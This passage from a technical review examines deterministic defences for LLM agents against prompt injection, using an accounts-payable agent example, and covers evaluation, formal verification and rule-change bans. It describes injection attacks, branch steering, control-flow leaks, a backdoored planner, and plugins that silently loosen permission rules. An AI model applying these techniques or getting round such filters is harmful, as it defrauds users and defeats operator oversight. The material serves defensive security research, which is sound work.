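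Whether FIDES would pay the thief depends on the policy it uses. The general form of the policy requires both the decision to pay and the values in the payment to be trusted, so it blocks payments to both the thief and the honest supplier. But the policy that Costa and colleagues tested for sending money doesn't check the labels on the values. The decision counts as trusted because the user asked for the payment and the planner never read the invoice, so under this policy the payment to the thief would go through.

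The obvious fix is to take only the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account in the company's register. Strict tracking still marks the result as untrusted, because the invoice determined which entry the program looked up. Someone has to accept that influence and explicitly instruct the program to treat the value as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Endorsement is reasonable here because the thief can only choose from a fixed list that doesn't include the thief's own account. With 64 registered suppliers, that choice carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information.

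The amount also comes from the invoice, and no register holds the correct figure, so Rules 2 and 3 still have to limit it. Labels therefore add to the checks on values without replacing them. Labels are more useful for protecting secrets. With them, the agent could open a bank file and then answer a supplier's question about a delivery, as long as nothing from the file reached the model that wrote the reply.

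Neither design treats the planner as fully untrusted. Costa and colleagues list the models among their trusted components. Suppose a planner with a backdoor writes the thief's account number into a program. The number would carry a trusted label because it didn't come from an outside document, so the integrity label wouldn't stop a payment to that account, though Rule 1 would.

### When the next step depends on the text

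A critic can object that agents are useful because they read something and then decide what to do. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures they examined to plans that the model had fixed before reading any data. In some runs, a helper agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned nearby ones, and the program continued with the wrong data.

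Defenders reply that a good planner can write the alternatives in advance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Foerster and colleagues got plans to work on screens the planner had never seen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

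An attacker can also try to trigger a particular branch of the agent's plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. Similarly, if the accounts-payable plan pays urgent invoices first, a thief can mark a fraudulent invoice urgent.

Some requests don't let the planner set its steps in advance. When CaMeL's planner was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, it once wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which carried out whatever the file contained. With the policies off, the attack succeeded. Garby and colleagues argue that labels can't distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a forged one in the same file. Both have the same origin, so the system can only refuse both or allow both.

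### When everything becomes untrusted

Completion rates are low with policies on largely because labels spread until little is permitted. TypeGuard, which checks an agent's programs using Haskell's types, had the same problem. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off but only 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The TypeGuard paper notes that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggests asking the user to confirm such flows. Aljumaily and colleagues simulate a similar approach, in which tainted data triggers human review.

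Garby and colleagues let the planner write endorsements into its program before it reads anything from outside. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its labels throughout, about twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times by replacing a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. The sample is small, with 16 different tasks. The planner also chooses what to endorse, so it could endorse the invoice's account number by mistake.

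### Leaks that the labels miss

Information can also leak through what a program doesn't do. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking misses a classic case, which for this company might look like this:

```
rich = True
low  = True
if balance > 100000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: email(supplier, "We can pay more")
```

When the balance is high, `low` becomes false and gets a secret label. The line that would change `rich` never runs, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. The supplier learns that the balance is above €100,000. An outsider would struggle to get CaMeL's planner to write such a program because the planner works from the user's request, but a faulty or malicious planner could write one.

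CaMeL's implementation had other flaws. Inserting an untrusted value into text made the system treat the resulting text as trusted. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter that tracks where data came from. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Their own interpreter has a machine-checked proof that, without endorsements, changing a secret can't change the probability of any public output, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken this protection for secrets. Perfect tracking of this kind must be cautious, because a monitor checks only one run, as with the email that promised payment today or on Thursday.

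Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. Every agent followed its own plan, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

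The fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keep the labels attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

### Who writes the labels and policies?

Researchers often avoid writing policies for CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off because any set they chose would have been arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) omitted CaMeL from one of its benchmarks, partly because CaMeL's policies are specific to each benchmark. Much of the recent evidence about CaMeL therefore concerns only its plan, without the policies.

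Someone has to label every data source, and the label may be a guess. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume that only an email's sender and recipients are allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because its planner writes the code that handles a tool's result before the tool has run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language built for security, since some of Python's features make programs hard to analyse.

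The accounts-payable agent has few data sources to label. Invoices are untrusted, bank files are secret, and the register is trusted as long as only careful people can edit it. A general office assistant would need a label for every shared folder, mailbox and calendar, and a new decision about each one whenever its write access changed.

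## How filters are tested and what the tests found

A filter that refused every request would stop every attack on the accounts-payable agent, but it would also stop the agent from paying anyone. A test therefore has to measure what a filter costs as well as what it prevents:

| Measure | Meaning | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that end in an unauthorised effect | A thief sends 100 invoices and gets money from 3 |
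| Worst severity | How bad the worst unauthorised effect was | A leaked bank file is worse than a misplaced note |
| Benign completion | Share of legitimate tasks the agent still finishes | The agent pays 90 of 100 honest invoices |
| False blocks | Share of legitimate actions the filter refuses | Rule 4 stops a harmless email about a delivery |
| Approvals per task | How often a person has to decide | A manager approves two requests for one invoice |
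| Delay | Time the check adds to each action | The filter takes 2 milliseconds, or 2 seconds |

### What a single number can hide

Aljumaily and colleagues score severity by tool, from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, changing a setting on industrial equipment 9 and sending out confidential data 10. Each attack episode gets the score of its worst unauthorised effect, and harm is the average score over all episodes. Two filters with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in harm.

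Test reports also have to give both missed attacks and false blocks, because a filter can score perfectly on one and badly on the other. Yang compared several defences on 300 actions. A list of 50 text patterns flagged none of the safe actions but missed 88% of the dangerous ones. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that Yang set up with a language model as the judge, missed none of the dangerous actions but flagged 96% of the safe ones. Yang's own rules missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and flagged 2.3% of the safe ones.

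A filter's error rate also depends on which cases are counted in the total. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues switched off their filter's check on supporting documents and reported that the filter then wrongly allowed 29% of all cases, or 57% of the attacks it should have stopped. The first figure is lower because its total includes harmless cases.

In the airline tests of *NOMOS*, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) once the filter was on. The agent also made far fewer state-changing calls, but task success held steady or improved.

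A false block can stop an agent from working at all. One draft rule in *NOMOS* required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, so it blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication. No conversation could get past that point, so the attack success rate would have been zero even though the agent could not serve legitimate customers.

Most of the delay in these systems comes from models. Yang's rules took a median of 1.7 milliseconds, while a language model judging the same actions over the internet took about 1.3 seconds. Either is fast enough for the accounts-payable agent, but the model's delay could slow a programming agent, which may make several calls a second.

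### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

A tester can't rely on error messages to find violations. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes customer-service tools that carry out any correctly formed call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without triggering an error. The tester has to check the result, such as which account received the money.

The judge must also work independently of the filter. Suppose both use the same code to read amounts, and that code reads "€7.000" as seven euros. The filter lets the payment through, the company pays €7,000, and the test records a harmless payment of €7.

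Aljumaily and colleagues wrote a separate judge that converts each action to standard form itself and does not use any of the defences. To check whether it correctly detected when the model had proposed the attacker's action, two of the researchers labelled 200 attack episodes by hand without seeing the judge's results. Their labels matched the judge's on 96% to 100% of the episodes in each sample. After the first round, they corrected the judge because it had counted reading a secret file as obeying the attacker even when the model did not send the secret anywhere.

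A filter can score too well when it shares assumptions with the judge, even if the two share no code. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had two people label 150 legal cases. The developers' own draft labels differed from theirs on 30 cases, and in all 30 the draft called for human review where both people would have allowed the action. VeriWeave's only errors were 30 needless reviews, so it would presumably have scored perfectly against the draft labels. Two general rule engines with equivalent policies also called for 30 needless reviews each, which suggests that the policy mattered more than the engine.

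Yang calls this problem "self-refereeing" and reports how it affected AgentTrust. Four optional rules that recognise invented web addresses from the test raise accuracy from 95% to 97%. Yang also repaired the filter after seeing which of 630 further scenarios it got wrong, then counted the same scenarios in the final score. That is a reasonable way to improve a filter, but the score no longer predicts how well it will handle new attacks.

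Even an independent judge has to interpret the policy. *NOMOS* reports that its unprotected airline agent broke the rules in 66.3% of state-changing calls under a strict reading of a clause about customer confirmation, and in 36.8% under a looser reading.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a filter against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance only to those attacks, but a real thief can learn how the company's filter works and write a different invoice. Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Its developers reported that it cut attack success from above 50% to below 2% on a fixed set, but attacks that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed with the defence in mind succeeded more than 95% of the time. They tested twelve defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

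Attacks also succeed more often when they are repeated. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resist better than others. An operator who saw only the single-attempt rate would still badly underestimate the risk.

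Those results concern defences that work through the model. To get past a deterministic filter, an attacker has to fool the model and also find a harmful action that the policy permits. That may well be harder, but few people have tested it properly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and can adjust the text to the filter, forge the origin of data, deceive human approvers and probe for leaks.

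The paper tests a small part of this on Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules. A language model writes Progent's rules for each task and may update them as the agent works, so the researchers adapted the attack by disguising the harmful action as a routine step, hoping the model would permit it. They ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites, and repeated the whole study three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it against the adapted attack.

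The adapted attack probably succeeded less often because disguising the instruction also made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The test therefore shows only that one attack failed. It didn't include an automated search for better attack text or an attack that used only permitted actions, which is the obvious way to attack a filter. The researchers openly acknowledge these gaps, though their company builds security tools on the same principle.

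With Progent, the agent finished 27% of its tasks under attack in this test, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. A filter with fixed rules would avoid those extra calls.

### Four monitors and two real models

The November 2026 study by Aljumaily and colleagues is closer to the strict design because fixed code makes every decision. It uses 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read emails, files, web pages and databases, where an attacker can plant instructions. The other seven perform actions such as sending email or changing equipment settings.

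The researchers built four monitors and ran their code on 33 attack variants, each of which would have achieved its goal without a filter. No model took part in this comparison:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants it would admit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the agent may use the tool | 27 of 33 |
| Simple value checks | The values in the call as well | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened value checks | The same values, with protection against disguised ones | 6 of 33 |
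| Task-bound permissions | Whether the user's request authorises the action, and whether confidential data could leave | 1 of 33 |

All four are deterministic and sit outside the model. An operator who knows only that a product has a "deterministic filter" knows very little about how strong the filter is.

They then put two real models behind each defence, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each combination of model and defence went through 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones. The defences also included a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, and a detector that used the same model to look for attacks. In the table, "proposed" means that the model requested the attacker's action, "executed" means that the attacker's goal was achieved, and "benign" is benign completion. All figures are percentages:

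| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: executed | 1.5B: benign | 7B: proposed | 7B: executed | 7B: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 66 | 50 | 86 | 86 | 99 |
| Warning in the prompt | 65 | 65 | 59 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47 | 42 | 54 | 42 | 40 | 100 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12 | 10 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tool list | 63 | 42 | 78 | 88 | 67 | 99 |
| Simple value checks | 67 | 10 | 73 | 81 | 21 | 100 |
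| Hardened value checks | 67 | 9 | 68 | 81 | 22 | 95 |
| Task-bound permissions | 64 | 1.3 | 71 | 84 | 7.7 | 99 |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the strongest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's action about as often as before, in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attacker succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 episodes with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. Every success was a false status report from a single task about pressure readings. If the researchers spread the episodes evenly across tasks, each task had 12, so the larger model falsified this report every time. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, but how often they did still depended on the model.

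In this table, the hardened checks appear to add nothing over the simple ones, although they let through a third as many variants in the first comparison. The models rarely disguised their actions, so there was little for the protection against disguises to block. A tester who relied on this table alone might remove that protection, and an attacker who varied the requests would then get through.

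The smaller model also finished more ordinary work with the strongest monitor (71%) than without it (50%). Without the monitor, it did something unauthorised in 40% of ordinary episodes, even though no attacker was involved. The monitor stopped those actions. A filter's effect on completion therefore depends partly on how badly the agent behaves without one.

The strongest monitor was bound to score well on most tasks because its permissions are the same set of actions that the judge counts as authorised. This is a serious limitation, which Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. A real operator has no such list and has to guess what users will need when writing the policy. The models are also small by current standards, and 13% of the smaller one's attack episodes ended in output that nobody could classify, which may hide further attacks.

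### When the detector did better

On these test results alone, spotlighting with a detector was a better defence for the larger model than the strongest monitor. With the detector, no attack succeeded in 156 episodes, and the agent finished every ordinary task.

A detector can also catch attacks that the monitor would miss. It scans incoming text, so it can flag an instruction to falsify a report before the model follows it. The monitor checks only the model's request to write the file, which is permitted.

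But the attacks were fixed in advance, and none was written to fool this detector. The detector did much worse with the smaller model, where 10% of attacks succeeded and the share of benign tasks completed fell to 37%. From the measured rates, the researchers calculated that an attacker making ten independent attempts with the best type of attack would have a 38% chance of succeeding against the smaller model's detector and an 8% chance against the strongest monitor. The monitor's limits would also hold against a cleverer attacker or a different model, so the detector is better used alongside the monitor than in place of it.

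### What the simulation adds

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated situations they did not test with real models. The simulation assumed that a model's chance of obeying an attacker rises steadily with the strength of the attack, and that a warning in the prompt lowers it by a fixed amount. They checked this on the 1.5B model with six types of attack, which they had simulated as six rising levels of strength. The model obeyed in 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of samples.

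The types of attack differ in kind, and a more forceful one can work less well, so obedience does not rise steadily with force. The warning was expected to divide the odds of obedience by about 4.5, but it had no detectable effect. The model obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without the warning and 18 of 144 with it.

The simulation's conclusion that a persistent attacker always defeats defences inside the model therefore has little support. It followed from a further assumption that those defences weaken with each attempt, but the larger model's detector didn't behave that way. The worst-case figures for the monitors are better supported because they assume a model that always obeys the attacker, so they don't depend on the rejected law.

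In that worst case, the attacker succeeded in 23% of episodes behind the strongest monitor, but average harm was 0.69 out of 10, and no effect scored 8 or more. These figures are consistent with the attacker succeeding in three of the 13 tasks, with a harm score of 3 each time (3 × 3 / 13 = 0.69). The low average is limited reassurance, because the scores depend on the tool used, not on the content. A false report that the pressure is normal scores 3, like any other unauthorised file, although an engineer who believes it might do more damage than someone who deletes a file.

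The results for human review are also simulated. Asking a person to approve only the most severe actions added 0.31 approvals per ordinary task and prevented nothing, because the monitor already refused every unauthorised action of that kind. Extending review to less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted data reduced harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and required 0.57 approvals per task. This suggests that people should review what the filter can't judge, such as the contents of a report. The simulation doesn't measure how many false reports a real manager would notice.

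### Missing rules

The filter can enforce only the rules it has. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this by deleting rules at random and giving an attacker full control of the model:

| Share of rules present | Harm with the strongest monitor | Harm with review after untrusted data as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 20% | 7.60 | 6.80 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
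| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |

With four-fifths of the rules in place, harm is still more than twice as high as with all of them, because the simulated attacker tries everything and finds any remaining gap. A real company can't know what share of the necessary rules it has, because it can't count the ones nobody has thought of.

*NOMOS* tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of those came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Progent's model wrote its rules from the user's request, so it had no basis for limiting who could receive the money. *NOMOS* took its rules from a written policy that allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. It let no money reach the attacker's account, but in one of the two tasks it also refused the genuine payment because the correct account number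 appeared only in the bill.

Even a complete policy still allows some harm. In 8 of the 288 attacks on *NOMOS*, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for, but sent it to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark doesn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker got nothing, but the user still lost money. The accounts-payable rules also let the agent pay a registered supplier money that the company doesn't owe. A policy can similarly allow a false report, or a fraudulent link in a permitted email. Stricter checks on the account, the address or the file name can't prevent these harms, because all of those are correct.

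### What zero successes can show

Three of the results above are 0 successes in 156 episodes. That doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. A common method for such cases, the 95% Wilson interval, gives an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (156 + 3.84) ≈ 2.4%

where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. If attacks really succeeded 2.4% of the time, a run of 156 failures would still happen about once in 44 tests. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 91% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,840 attempts without a single success.

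Even 2.4% is too optimistic as an estimate for new tasks, because the 156 episodes came from only 13 tasks, and repeating a task mostly tests the same rules again. The strongest monitor's failures all fell on one task, which shows how much results depend on the task. By the same formula, a filter with no failures on 13 tasks could still have a weakness in up to 23% of similar tasks.

A much larger test can have the same problem. VeriWeave made no errors on 60,000 synthetic cases, which would put the upper limit on its error rate below 0.01%, but that limit applies only to cases from the program that generated them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sensibly calculate their intervals from 30 separate runs rather than treating the cases as 60,000 independent observations.

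### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every request at once, including those an attacker has yet to invent. Engineers often use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true and can establish that none exist. For Rule 1 of the accounts-payable policy, the check would work like this:

1. A compiler turns the policy into a formula, Allow(r, s), which is true when the policy allows request r in recorded state s.
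2. The engineer writes down what must never happen, which is a payment to an account that differs from the one on record.
3. The solver searches for a request and a state that satisfy

   Allow(r, s) ∧ account(r) ≠ registered_account(supplier(r), s)

4. If no solution exists, the policy can never allow such a payment. If one exists, the solver returns it as an example.

The same method would have caught the negative payment that once satisfied Rule 2. If an engineer had asked whether the policy could ever allow a payment of zero or less, the method would have produced an example, such as minus €4,000, without the engineer having to think of that amount.

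Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the Cedar rule language with such checks in mind. *Cedar* (2024) describes a way to translate rules into formulas so that the analysis can always reach an answer (decidability), misses no violations (soundness) and reports only real ones (completeness). The language makes this possible by limiting what its rules can express.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how a solver can catch a mistake that looks harmless. In its example, a photo-sharing service lets owners view all their photos and lets everyone view public ones. A developer splits this policy into three tidier rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The solver finds that the new policy allows less than the old one because owners can no longer see their own private photos, an error that a few tests with public photos would have missed.

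In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) built machine-checked versions of five such analyses. They determine whether a policy refuses everything, whether it allows everything, whether it allows everything another policy allows, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies have no permitted request in common. Typical queries took less than 20 milliseconds to prepare and less than 40 to solve. The analyses found probable mistakes in three of eight example applications, where a rule was redundant or another rule made it pointless.

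The underlying framework took 505 hours of proof work, but modelling and proving the five analyses then took one working day. An operator who uses Cedar benefits from these proofs without having to write any. For a policy as small as the accounts-payable one, there is little reason to skip these checks.

### Where a proof stops

The program that applies the rules can have bugs even if the rules are right. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS checks for them. AWS wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it refuses any request that no rule permits, that a matching "forbid" rule always wins, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Customers run a separate program, written in Rust and about nine times as long. Nobody has proved that the two agree, so AWS feeds millions of random policies and requests to both every day and looks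 for differences.

The proofs found 4 bugs and the tests found another 21. One of the four made a checking program run forever on inputs so rare that random testing never produced them. The tests found bugs in code that had no model, such as the policy parser, but they missed some parser bugs because the test generator produced only correctly written policies. Disselkoen and colleagues are therefore right to use both methods. An operator who reads that an engine is "formally verified" should ask which program the proof covers.

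A proved property can also guarantee less than it seems to. In Cedar, a rule that causes an error while running has no effect on the decision, so a "forbid" rule with a misspelled field name can fail on every request and never forbid anything. The theorem that a matching "forbid" rule always blocks the request is still true, since the faulty rule never matches. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes beforehand if someone runs it.

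Torlak's guarantees assume that the solver works correctly, and they cover only the facts in the request and the stored records. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar keeps no memory of earlier actions. Other software would have to supply the history that Rules 3 and 4 need. A solver can prove that the policy refuses a payment when the day's recorded total is too high, but not that the software updates the total before the next payment arrives.

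Some systems extend proofs to sequences of actions. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before it runs, using a program verifier called Dafny. The verifier must prove that each call meets its tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run complies with the policy. These proofs rely on a description of what each tool does. If a payment tool is described as paying once, but a network fault makes it pay twice, the proof doesn't apply to the real tool.

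People must also choose what to prove. If someone typed €50,000 into Rule 2 instead of €5,000, a solver would expose the error only if the engineer asked whether the policy could allow a payment above €5,000. An engineer who copied the limit from the policy would ask about €50,000, and the proof would succeed. The engineer should get the figure from the finance department, for the same reason that the judge in a test shouldn't reuse the filter's code.

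## What a ban on runtime rule changes forbids

If someone raises the limit in Rule 2, earlier proofs and test results no longer apply to the rules in force. The strict design avoids this by banning runtime rule changes, which are changes to the policy while the system it governs is running. Engineers can mean different things by such a ban, so a usable definition has to specify what may not be changed, by whom, and until when.

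### Three strengths of the ban

Suppose someone wants to raise the €5,000 limit while the accounts-payable agent is working. Whether they can depends on how strong the ban is:

| Strength of the ban | Who could still raise the limit | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot change the rules | A plugin, another program in the system or a person | Whatever that program or person needs to edit the policy |
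| Nothing inside the running system can | An administrator, through a channel the running system can't use | A login and an edit |
| Nobody can until a new version is released | Nobody | A review, new tests and a release |

A company can satisfy the weakest ban by giving the model no tool for editing the policy. But another component may still be able to edit it, and may do so at the request of someone who shouldn't have that power. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in Claude Code. A plugin or remote service that answers the agent's permission prompts can include rule changes in its answer, and Claude Code then writes them into the operator's settings. A service that the operator trusted only to approve single actions could therefore remove one of the operator's restrictions, even without access to the settings file. Most of the other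 agent systems in the study also had some design that let another party lift the operator's restrictions. The second ban forbids such changes because the program that writes them is part of the running system.

The ban must cover the filter's code and any setting that determines which policy the filter loads, as well as the rules. Fei and colleagues found that a plugin could replace the decision-making procedure in DeepSeek Harness, which runs AI agents, and in Koishi, a chatbot framework. The system then granted a request it had previously refused, and kept granting it after the plugin stopped, even though nobody had edited a rule.

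Some systems fix the rules only for one task or session, which gives little protection against a thief who can start a new task by sending another invoice.

### Rule text and the state it reads

In the function f(r, v, s), the ban holds the policy version v fixed and lets the state s change. For example, the day's total is part of the state and rises with every payment, but the text of Rule 3 stays the same all day.

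This distinction is easy to abuse. A programmer could write a single rule, "Allow whatever the permissions table allows", and put everything else in the table. The policy version would never change, but anyone who could edit the table would control the company's money. A ban on changing the text therefore does little unless there are also limits on who can write the state.

One way to tell whether a value belongs to the policy is to ask whether someone could check it against the facts. An employee can compare the day's total with the bank's records and phone a supplier to confirm an account number. The €5,000 limit is a decision by the company, with no fact to check it against, so it belongs to the policy wherever the company stores it.

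An engineer should also work out the worst that each person or program that can change the state could do without changing the rules' text. If the agent could reset the day's total to zero, Rule 3 would stop nothing. Only the filter should update that total, using the payments it has approved.

### Six borderline cases

**A new supplier record.** When Maria adds a supplier to the register, she records a fact and leaves the text of Rule 1 unchanged, but the filter now permits payments that it refused a minute earlier. Even the strictest ban can allow this if the security argument lists everyone who can write to the register and the list includes no untrusted component. If the agent could add suppliers, it could choose whom to pay, which would defeat the purpose of even the weakest ban without any edit to the rules.

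The finance department might want to change the €5,000 limit without calling a programmer, so the company could store the number in a database. Anyone who can edit that entry can then change the policy. The company can reduce the risk by putting a ceiling in the filter's fixed text. If c is the stored number, the filter enforces a limit of min(c, 5000), so editing c can lower the limit but can't raise it above €5,000.

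If Rule 1 fetched a trade association's list of suppliers from the web and accepted anyone on it, whoever controlled the site could decide who gets paid, and the site would become part of the trusted computing base. A fetched list of blocked accounts is less dangerous because new entries can only stop payments, although deleting an entry could let a payment through. Under the strictest ban, the operator has to include a dated copy of the list in each release and accept that it will go out of date.

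**An "always allow" button.** Approving one exact payment only adds a fact to the state, but clicking "always allow" creates a new rule, so the two stronger bans exclude the button. The effect of excluding it depends on who uses it. Fei and colleagues examined 70 tools that forward Claude Code's permission prompts to a phone, web page or chat. In 37 of them, the remote user can send back only a decision. In 25, the remote user can also choose from rule changes the software suggests, and 5 accept rule changes written at the remote end. (The code of the other three was inconclusive.) Only 2 of the 2,227 marketplace plugins in the study send policy changes.

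An operator can also apply different bans to different rules. Claude Code has a set of "managed" rules that an administrator controls and that no answer to a prompt can change. A rule in this set that denies an action overrides any permission saved elsewhere, so the company could put its hard limits in this set and keep the button for everything else.

Suppose the boiler breaks and the company has to pay a registered heating firm €12,000 by Friday. Raising the limit in Rule 2 for a few days would be a rule change, and someone would have to remember to undo it. The released policy could instead include a rule that lets the finance director enter a temporary exception for one registered supplier, up to €15,000, that lapses within seven days. Entering an exception would then change the filter's state, not its rules. Because an exception could be in force at any time, the security argument can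 establish only a €15,000 limit on a single payment.

**A policy written in the prompt.** An operator could write the five rules into the model's prompt and never edit them. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a security framework for agents that includes policies in the prompt. In one example, the policy for an assistant that processes invoices requires a person to confirm bank accounts. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misinterpret such policies or follow them only in part.

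A ban on runtime changes accomplishes nothing for rules that the model interprets, because their effect can change with each invoice the model reads even if their text stays the same. The framework also includes permissions that ordinary code checks when the agent calls a tool, and a ban could protect those.

### Tranquility and System Z

The question of what may change while a system runs is much older than AI agents. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of security for US military computers. In their model, each user and file has a label, such as "secret" or "unclassified". Users may not read files above their level, and they may not write to files below it, since users at lower levels could then read secrets copied there.

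Young points out in the lecture slides *Tranquility and BLP* that the two rules about reading and writing don't prohibit someone from relabeling a top-secret file as unclassified, whatever its contents, even though doing so would plainly violate confidentiality.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes an extreme case, an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever anyone requests access to anything, System Z moves every user and file to the lowest security level, adds the missing permission to its table and grants the request. Every state it reaches meets the security model's definition of a secure state, yet any user can read any file. An accounts-payable version would add whatever account the agent proposed to the supplier register and then apply Rule 1, so every payment would pass. McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict the changes between states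 as well as the states themselves.

The usual restriction on changing labels is called tranquility. Strong tranquility forbids any change during the system's lifetime, while weak tranquility allows changes that don't violate the security policy.

McLean thought a model that never permitted violations of tranquility would be "too confining to be practical", and noted that Bell and LaPadula's own worked example broke the principle. Under Rule 4, the agent in effect starts the day unclassified and becomes secret when it opens a bank file, after which it may not send email outside the company. Strong tranquility would require the company to give the agent a permanent label, so the agent could either never open a bank file or never email a supplier. Strong tranquility is therefore stricter in this respect than even the strictest ban on rule changes, which fixes the text of Rule 4 but lets the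 record of what the agent has read change.

### Separating administration from use

Other designs restrict who may change the rules, but not when. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model for businesses, which often care more about accurate accounts than about secrecy. Only approved programs may alter important data, and a list specifies who may run each program on which data. Only the person who certifies a program may change its list, and that person may not run the program. In an accounts department, the person who decides who can use the payment tool could not make payments with it. The certifier can change the list on an ordinary working day, so the model resembles the second ban more than the third.

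SELinux, a security system for Linux, separates the same two powers in software. According to Fei and colleagues, it distinguishes requesting a decision from loading a new policy. A program that constantly needs decisions about which files it may open doesn't need the power to change the rules behind those decisions.

SELinux can also restrict the people who write the policy. A "neverallow" rule names an operation that no other rule may permit. The compiler, which turns the written policy into the form the system loads, rejects any policy that breaks this rule. A neverallow rule against paying unregistered accounts would catch a careless edit to the accounts-payable policy before release. But because the compiler makes this check, the rule gives no protection if someone can load a policy compiled without it.

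### Can anyone predict where changes will lead?

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied a general form of Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, who might gain access to a file by first gaining the power to change permissions. They considered systems in which commands can change the table of permissions. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and another might create a new user. They asked whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell of the table that did not already contain it, and proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every such system.

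Their proof shows that a permission table can imitate a computer. The rights in its cells serve as the memory, and the commands as the program. They arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any program will halt, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

The result depends on commands that can add users or files without limit. In a company with five employees, four tools and one possible right for each pair, the table has 20 cells. A computer could search all 2^20 possible tables, about a million. If nobody can change the table, the engineer can simply read the entry.

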